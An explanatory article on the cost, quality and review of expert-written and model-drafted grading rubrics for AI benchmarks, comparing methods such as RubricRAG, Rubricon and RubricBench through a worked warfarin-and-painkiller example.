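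More expensive judges did not always grade better. GPT-4o cost $120 per submission, nearly twice as much as o3-mini, but was less accurate. OpenAI's o1 cost $830 and was only slightly better than o3-mini. The cheapest judge, GPT-4o mini, cost $8, but its F1 of 0.59 was not far above random guessing.

Wang and colleagues found an even larger price difference on about half of ProfBench's verdicts, where Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46 and GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.70. The two models tied on a measure that combined agreement with experts and fairness to different models' answers, after the researchers adjusted how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B did for each type of criterion.

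Judging can be a small part of a benchmark's budget, as two benchmarks from November 2026 show. *DRBench Pro* spent an average of $0.27 per report on judging, or $629 for 2,304 reports. The 12 reports in its human check had about 308 criteria each, so a verdict on one criterion probably costs around a tenth of a cent. *JHealthBench-L* paid physicians about 860,000 yen for its 80 cases. Its main judge ran on the researchers' own hardware, and its commercial model calls cost $60 in total, including those that produced some of the answers.

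At these prices, a cheaper judge hardly changes the break-even point. If experts cost $105 per answer, the break-even point is 29 answers whether the judge costs $1 or $0.27. The main way to save money is to spend less on writing the rubric or to use it more often.

### What makes a rubric more expensive

Long tasks take longer to understand and usually need more criteria. A clinician can read a short conversation in a few minutes, but the engineers who drafted PaperBench's rubrics had to understand a research paper well enough to list every step needed to reproduce it.

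Reviewing criteria can take as much time as writing them. JHealthBench-L allotted half of its planned time to review. LexRubric assigned three experts to every question, which tripled its cost. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, and each of those went back to its writer.

Some expert-written rubrics never reach the finished benchmark. The clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed an automated test and 1,646 went into use. (The paper's cost analysis uses a slightly different count, 3,108 instead of 3,060.) At $100 an hour, the paper's figure is $29.50 per accepted rubric, but dividing the same total by the number of rubrics in use gives about $56.

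Rare specialists charge more and are harder to recruit. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, candidates had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes, and promising ones then took a paid test of one to two hours in writing questions and rubrics. The organisers kept checking the experts' work and removed those who did poorly. *PaperBench* reports that it was hard to train other people to write rubrics to the required standard, which limits how far a team can speed up the work by hiring.

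A rubric also needs maintenance. If the NHS changed its advice and the pharmacist spent an hour revising the warfarin rubric, the total cost would rise to $525 and the break-even point from 81 replies to 101. Experts also have to write harder criteria or find harder cases when models improve and scores approach the maximum. Over seven versions of the clinical tool, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. Shah and colleagues point out that any scale with a maximum separates answers near the top poorly.

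### Which savings harm quality

Skipping rubric tests saves work but is risky. In the clinical study, each clinician chose the best and worst of several sample notes before writing a rubric. A rubric passed only if the judge scored the best note above the worst in every combination of three repeated gradings. Nearly half of the 5,797 rubrics failed. Some were probably early drafts that the clinician later fixed, but without the test nobody would have known which ones needed fixing.

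Ordinary review doesn't catch everything either. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, did 96 of them, a fifth of the total, from scratch. They found a minor problem with the question, the rubric or other task information in 10%. At 1.37 hours per task, this took about 130 hours, which would cost roughly $13,800 at Mercor's average rate. The developers then applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset.

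Paying a fixed price per question makes a budget predictable but rewards experts for finishing quickly. A hurried expert is likely to write only the obvious criteria and omit the implicit ones. LexRubric paid more for difficult questions and had several experts write rubrics independently before merging them, which should reduce this risk. It had no group paid by the hour for comparison, so the effect on quality is unknown. Tight deadlines could plausibly do the same harm, though neither news report describes any.

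Contractors paid by the hour can let a chatbot do the work and still bill for the time. Mercor requires its workers to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that some had been caught using AI to critique AI. If this happens on a rubric project, the developer pays a specialist's rate for criteria written by a model and mistakenly believes they are independent of models. The developer still has to review the criteria to judge their quality, because tracking software can only show that someone was working.

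Sharing criteria between tasks is safer. In *FinEvo-Bench*, the six tasks in each group follow the same professional procedure and share one rubric. Two experts prepare the rubric, and before the experiments begin, one of them applies it to all six tasks to check that it fits. A pharmacist could write one set of criteria on bleeding risk for questions about several painkillers, then add the facts specific to each drug.

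## Having models draft criteria for experts to review

If a model writes the first draft of a rubric, the specialist only has to correct it. But in 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as OpenAI's o1 could not reliably write an entire rubric for PaperBench, whose rubrics are among the most demanding.

By July 2026, models were doing better at the same kind of task. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models write checklists for grading attempts to reproduce research papers, then compared the resulting scores with those from reference rubrics. The best of four drafting set-ups came close to the human baseline, but the drafts often split the work too finely, tended to produce high scores and adapted too little to each paper's field. The better set-ups also brought the scores closer to the reference scores more than they brought the criteria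 closer to the reference criteria. A draft can therefore produce reasonable scores even if many of its criteria differ from an expert's.

### From one prompt to repeated refinement

The simplest method is to give a model the question and ask for a rubric. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) did this in *RubricRAG* with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on HealthBench questions. One question came from someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' rubric covered arranging transport with the post's staff and handling specific complications, such as heavy bleeding after the birth. The model's ten criteria were sensible but mostly general, such as recommending an immediate transfer if complications arise.

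The draft also got its negative criteria backwards. All five subtract points for good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17, so a perfect reply would score (17 − 17)/17 = 0. Across 300 questions, replies written by physicians averaged −0.035 on the model's rubrics and 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics. If this mistake is common in the drafts, it could explain much of the difference.

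A second method is to show the model some expert rubrics first. RubricRAG searches for similar questions that already have expert rubrics and adds them, with their rubrics, to the prompt (20 questions for HealthBench). Its draft for the question about labour was more specific to a rural post, and only one of its negative criteria was backwards. On average, the share of expert criteria with no close match in the draft fell from 56% to 41%. But the drafts became more repetitive. For example, one criterion rewarded a reply for stressing the need for a transfer, and another penalised it for not doing so.

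Dhole and Agichtein also measured the rank correlation between scores from the drafts and scores from the physicians' rubrics. It rose from 0.43 with a single prompt to 0.55 with RubricRAG, but only part of the gain came from choosing similar questions. The 0.55 was measured with the model's intermediate reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the correlation was 0.50 with similar questions and 0.47 with randomly chosen ones.

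A third method is to show the model a strong answer and a weak one and ask what separates them, as the pharmacist did in the earlier example. The resulting criteria are more likely to distinguish real answers, but they may reflect incidental features of the answers shown. For this reason, RubricBench, a test described below, showed its rubric writers only the question.

Finally, a model can test a draft on sample answers and revise it. For example, the method by Shen and colleagues splits any criterion that most answers meet. Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues published in October 2026, refines drafts in a similar way and also compares strong and weak answers.

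### Rubricon step by step

Rubricon works with any language model. In the main tests, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 mini graded sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model.

1. Generate and select. The model writes five separate drafts, using the question, the stronger model's answers and any reference material from experts. Rubricon keeps the draft whose criteria have the highest average strong–weak edge, meaning that the stronger model's answers meet them more often than the weaker model's do.
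2. Add. Four checks look for missing criteria:
   - Gap fill takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
   - Prompt coverage lists what the question explicitly asks for and adds a criterion for anything the draft doesn't fully cover.
   - Negative probing has the model write deliberately bad answers that the draft might fail to penalise. A separate reviewer, also a model, sees only the question and one such answer, and lists its defects. Relevant defects that the rubric doesn't cover become criteria.
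   - Completeness probing has the model write an answer meant to satisfy every criterion. The reviewer then lists what a good answer would still need.
3. Prune. Rubricon removes a criterion if the weaker model's answers meet it clearly more often, or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could meet it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps once.

Suppose the draft criteria for the warfarin question cover only the warning about ibuprofen and the advice to take paracetamol. In negative probing, the model might write a reply that gives both but also suggests aspirin. In completeness probing, the reviewer might notice that the reply doesn't mention the signs of bleeding. Each gap would become a new criterion.

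Pruning can remove criteria that matter for safety. Rubricon uses only positive weights, so a dangerous mistake has to be written as something the answer "does not" do, and an evasive answer can meet such a criterion. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a friend who can hardly breathe after eating peanuts, and Rubricon removed the criterion that the reply does not reassure the user they can safely manage this at home.

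On that question, pruning raised the rank correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.42 to 0.93. The removed criteria evidently did little to help rank the eight replies tested, perhaps because all eight treated the case as an emergency. A reviewer who needs the rubric to catch a dangerous reply should restore the relevant criterion, reworded as a fault with a negative weight.

### How closely Rubricon matches expert rubrics

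To test the finished rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight other models answer each question. They ranked the eight answers once with Rubricon's rubric and once with the experts', then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. ACE, one of the benchmarks in the table, covers consumer questions about shopping, DIY, gaming and food.

| Benchmark | Questions | Correlation, first draft | Correlation, after two rounds | Criteria per expert rubric | Criteria per Rubricon rubric |
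|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 28 | 0.345 | 0.424 | 30.5 | 41.9 |
| ACE | 80 | 0.352 | 0.385 | 7.4 | 25.0 |
| PRBench | 656 | 0.421 | 0.516 | 16.6 | 38.8 |
| HealthBench | 1,704 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 14.7 | 23.4 |

The average correlation after two rounds is 0.428, compared with 0.393 for Shen and colleagues' method, the best alternative. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.43 means that the two rubrics put about 65% of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This agreement is too weak for a draft to replace an expert's rubric on a single question.

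These figures can't be compared with RubricRAG's 0.55, because Dhole and Agichtein scored one reply per question and tested whether the two rubrics agreed on which questions had received good replies. Rubricon's test ranks answers to the same question, which is closer to how a benchmark uses a rubric.

It is also hard to say how high the correlation could be, because the paper doesn't report how well rubrics by two independent experts agree. In the business study described earlier, even rubrics that graders had approved gave scores that only moderately matched the graders' own.

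Rubricon also had expert material for some of its drafts. For PRBench, it received an expert's step-by-step reasoning on each question, and for HealthBench, an expert's reply. Another drafting method in the same tests scored 0.353 on PRBench with this reasoning and some sample answers, and 0.226 without them. A team with no expert material would therefore probably get results closer to those for ProfBench and ACE.

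Most of the improvement came from the later steps. Choosing the best of five drafts raised the average correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364, and the next two checks added nothing. Negative probing, the most productive step, raised it to 0.388, completeness probing to 0.395 and pruning to 0.408. The second round accounts for the rest of the improvement. A specialist could do negative probing with an ordinary chatbot by asking it for a bad answer that meets every criterion.

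Simply combining all five drafts worked nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.402, but the combined rubrics averaged 103 criteria, compared with 32 for Rubricon. A reviewer would have to read about three times as many criteria, many of them near-duplicates. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried having models remove duplicates, but the models either deleted distinct criteria or left real duplicates in place, so the reviewer still has to remove duplicates by hand.

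Unlike Dhole and Agichtein, they found that including expert rubrics for other questions in the prompt didn't help. They suggest the questions may have differed too much, or the prompt may already have contained enough guidance. Comparing answers with an expert's reference answer didn't work well either, because the model turned the expert's particular choices into requirements.

Drafts that no expert has reviewed can still be useful for training, where errors on individual questions matter less. A small model trained on Rubricon's rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench questions scored 20.5% higher on physicians' rubrics for 500 other questions than it had before training. The paper doesn't report how much it would have gained from training on the physicians' rubrics.

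### What drafts leave out

In a harder test, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each question, and a senior reviewer combined them into a rubric, usually with four to six criteria. Model judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the better answer.

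| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges did only slightly better than guessing with their own rubrics but were right more than four times in five with human-written ones, so they could apply good criteria but not write them. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

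More computation didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% when it wrote up to 32 rubrics for a question, and at about 58% when it repeatedly revised one. It reached 75.4% with just two criteria chosen at random from the human rubric. Rubricon chose the better answer in only 59.8% of comparisons on the same benchmark, even after Tkachenko and colleagues excluded those where the two scores were close.

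Many of the failures in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' examples arose because the model wrote its rubric as if the question could be answered as asked. One user wanted to know what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the missing information. The model's rubric checked the calculation, so it rewarded a reply that invented a rate of 3% and penalised one that asked. Another user wanted a program to convert "all the cases" of one database language into another. The human rubric required the reply to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's required particular software tools that the user hadn't mentioned.

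The same thing could easily happen with medical advice. If a patient asks, "Can I take a painkiller with my blood thinner?", the right reply may begin by asking which drugs they mean. A model that assumes warfarin and ibuprofen could write nine accurate criteria without requiring the reply to ask which drugs the patient means.

The results were worst on safety questions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer only 25% of the time with its own rubrics, which is well below chance. It chose correctly 91% of the time with the human rubrics, which stated when to refuse.

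Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared model-written criteria with human ones. Five drafting methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out. In a separate comparison, 13.7% of model-written criteria were strict about something unimportant, compared with 8.4% of human ones.

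Some researchers think models can write good criteria without an expert's corrections. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had models propose a large pool of criteria for 104 financial questions, then kept those that produced consistent verdicts and separated good reports from bad. The only human check compared a sample of the model judges' verdicts with those of experts, and they agreed well enough. This shows that the judges can apply the criteria, but not that a financial expert would choose them. If all the models omit the same requirement, filtering their proposals can't add it.

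A model may also be a poor choice for testing criteria it drafted. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi found that models write understandable criteria suited to the task and can apply their own criteria consistently. But according to a survey by Chen and colleagues that discusses this work, this consistency does not hold when other models are involved. A pilot should therefore include people and a judge model from a different developer.

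The leading models of December 2026 are newer than the ones in these studies and may write better drafts. Comparing their drafts with the human rubrics in RubricBench would be one way to check.

### When a model rewrites an expert's criteria

A specialist might prefer to write rough criteria and let a model polish them. Sharma and colleagues tested something like this on ResearchRubrics and reported that it "catastrophically" reduced agreement between judges and people. Macro F1 fell by 19 to 22 points for met/not-met verdicts and by 15 to 19 points for three-level verdicts. On reports by Google's research agent, for example, met/not-met macro F1 fell from 0.760 to 0.564.

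The instructions to the model explain much of this. They told it to keep the original meaning, but also to add facts that answers should cover and "any information that may be missing", in a single sentence of about 100 words. A model that followed them would often make a criterion more demanding. For instance, it might turn "The response says that the patient can take paracetamol" into this:

"The response says that the patient can take paracetamol (e.g. 500 mg tablets) at the lowest dose that controls the pain, and warns against taking more than 2 g in 24 hours for longer than a few days."

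A reply that only names paracetamol meets the first version but fails the second. The new version also combines more than one requirement and overlaps with two other criteria in the warfarin rubric.

The paper doesn't mention anyone regrading the reports with the new wording, so the human verdicts were apparently based on the original criteria. If so, a judge could apply a rewritten criterion perfectly and still disagree with them. The fall in agreement would then show that the rewriting changed what the criteria required. It wouldn't show that the new wording was harder to apply, because testing that would require people to grade with the new wording too.

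Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert curation, but their result supports a narrower warning because they tested only one prompt, which asked for more detail. A model asked only to replace a vague word might do much less damage. The specialist can check any rewrite by grading a few borderline answers with both the original and the rewrite. If a verdict changes, the specialist should decide whether the new verdict is right before accepting the new wording.

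### How to review a draft

A reviewer with a clear goal can improve a rubric's structure as well as its wording. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed a draft rubric to ensure that the criteria covered the quality of consulting work without overlapping and that graders would not have to make the same judgment twice. The review reduced a two-level structure to five broad criteria and moved the requirements of particular questions into separate yes-or-no checks. A reviewer who was asked only whether each criterion looked right might have approved them all without changing the structure.

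The order in which the reviewer sees things probably matters too. The following order comes from the faults described above, not from a trial of its own:

1. Show the specialist only the question. Ask for a few lines on what a good answer must do, what the most dangerous mistakes would be, and whether the question can be answered as asked.
2. Show the draft without its weights. The specialist accepts, edits or deletes each criterion.
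3. Compare the draft with the specialist's notes and add whatever is missing.
4. Have the specialist set the weights.
5. Grade a few answers, including a weak one and an empty one.

The first step takes a few minutes, produces the kind of criteria that made the most difference in RubricBench, and gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. The last step can show that the draft favours high scores, a tendency Hong and colleagues found, or that its negative criteria are backwards.

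The table shows how the pharmacist might review a model's draft for the warfarin question. The draft is invented.

| Drafted criterion | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The response states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding. | Accept | It is correct, and a layperson can check it. |
| The response suggests a safer painkiller. | Edit to name paracetamol | A layperson may not know which painkillers are safer. |
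| The response does not recommend aspirin. | Edit to "recommends aspirin", with a negative weight | An empty reply would earn points. |
| The response advises caution when taking ibuprofen with warfarin. | Delete | It rewards the phrase that patients read as a yes. |
| The response presents its advice as a numbered list. | Delete | The patient didn't ask for a list, and the advice is no safer in one. |
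| (Nothing in the draft) | Add a criterion on seeing a doctor or pharmacist about the pain | The draft ignores the fact that the pain has lasted two weeks. |

The fourth criterion is the most dangerous because it sounds responsible, so a reviewer working quickly might accept it. The rubric would then reward the advice the pharmacist wanted to prevent. The last decision is the easiest to forget because nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to make it.

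An expert's approval doesn't guarantee that a layperson can apply a criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts regrade 367 verdicts from ProfBench, whose criteria experts had written and reviewed. The non-experts agreed with the experts only 64% of the time (kappa 0.28), while GPT-5 mini agreed 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.46). Even after expert review, a model-drafted rubric needs a pilot with a layperson, just like one written from scratch.

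### How long review takes

The largest published figure for review time comes from *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 132 research tasks. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark's 9,430 criteria came from automatic extraction, self-evaluation, manual revision and more than 400 hours of expert review. That is about 2.5 minutes per criterion, or three hours for a task with 71 criteria. The total human time was higher if the manual revision was separate from the review.

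This is much faster than the 65 minutes per criterion for ResearchRubrics, but those 65 minutes include inventing the questions. Li and colleagues built their benchmark on investigative articles by experts, who had already done the research and decided what was important. A better comparison may be the 3.5 minutes per criterion for the short clinical rubrics, whose writers could also start from a partly filled rubric. By that comparison, reviewing a long draft is not obviously much quicker than writing a short rubric.

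For *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, experts drafted the rubrics together with a model. The 26 experts included medical professionals, lawyers, financial analysts and software engineers. Each first draft typically took 45 to 60 minutes and at least six exchanges with the model. The finished rubrics average 39.3 criteria, so the first draft took little more than a minute per criterion.

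Much of the work came after the first draft. A second expert reviewed each draft and proposed changes. The team then used the rubric to grade Perplexity's own research agent. If the agent scored above 90%, either the question was too easy or the rubric too lenient, and the team returned the task to the first expert. This happened with about 45% of tasks. Another domain expert and an AI expert did a final review and sent back about 10% of the rubrics. The first drafts for 100 tasks would have taken 75 to 100 hours, but *DRACO* gives no total that includes the later rounds.

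Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review automatically generated rubrics. They write that this still saves an enormous amount of time, but give no measurement. The saving is plausible for a long rubric on a familiar subject, where typing out the obvious criteria takes much of the time. It is probably smaller if the draft contains many unnecessary criteria, because the expert has to read and consider each one before deleting it.

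### Anchoring and unnoticed omissions

Reviewers tend to stay close to the draft they are given, which psychologists call anchoring bias. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues did not use models to draft the rubrics in ResearchRubrics, and they criticised another benchmark for having people only review a model's rubrics. But they did not measure this bias, and their own second and third experts also reviewed someone else's draft.

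None of these projects compared experts who reviewed a draft with experts who wrote a rubric for the same question from scratch, so it is unknown how much time a draft saves at the same quality. A comparison would need to count all the time spent, including later corrections, and have independent specialists judge which rubric left out more essential requirements.

Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern that rubrics drafted by models will stay incomplete after expert review. In RubricBench, even the best drafting method missed almost half of the human criteria. To complete such a draft, a reviewer has to add the missing criteria as well as delete the bad ones. But if the draft omits steps that experts take automatically, reading it won't remind them to add those steps.

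A model's draft may also remind experts of criteria they would have missed, such as a side effect or a legal exception, especially when they are tired or the list is long. The best arrangement may be for the specialist to write the essential criteria first and the model to then propose additions for the specialist to accept or reject. This saves less time than starting from a model's draft, but the specialist's first ideas come from the question rather than from the model.

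Some of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the findings. Most of Sharma's team worked at Scale AI, which sells training data produced by people, and Tkachenko and colleagues work at Handshake AI, which supplies experts to AI developers. Both groups conclude that experts are still necessary. Perplexity designed DRACO's rubrics with a data supplier, The LLM Data Company, and Perplexity's agent came first on the benchmark. But Dhole and Agichtein, who work at a university, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, from universities and the technology company Tencent, also found serious gaps in model-written rubrics, so commercial interest is unlikely to fully explain the conclusion that experts are needed.

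A team can measure how often its reviewers miss omissions by removing an essential criterion from a good draft and counting how many reviewers add it back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten pharmacists receive the warfarin draft without the criterion on aspirin and only six add it. A single reviewer would then miss a dangerous omission about 40% of the time, and two working independently would both miss it about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The 16% assumes that their oversights are unrelated, but two pharmacists who rely on the same draft may well overlook the same thing.
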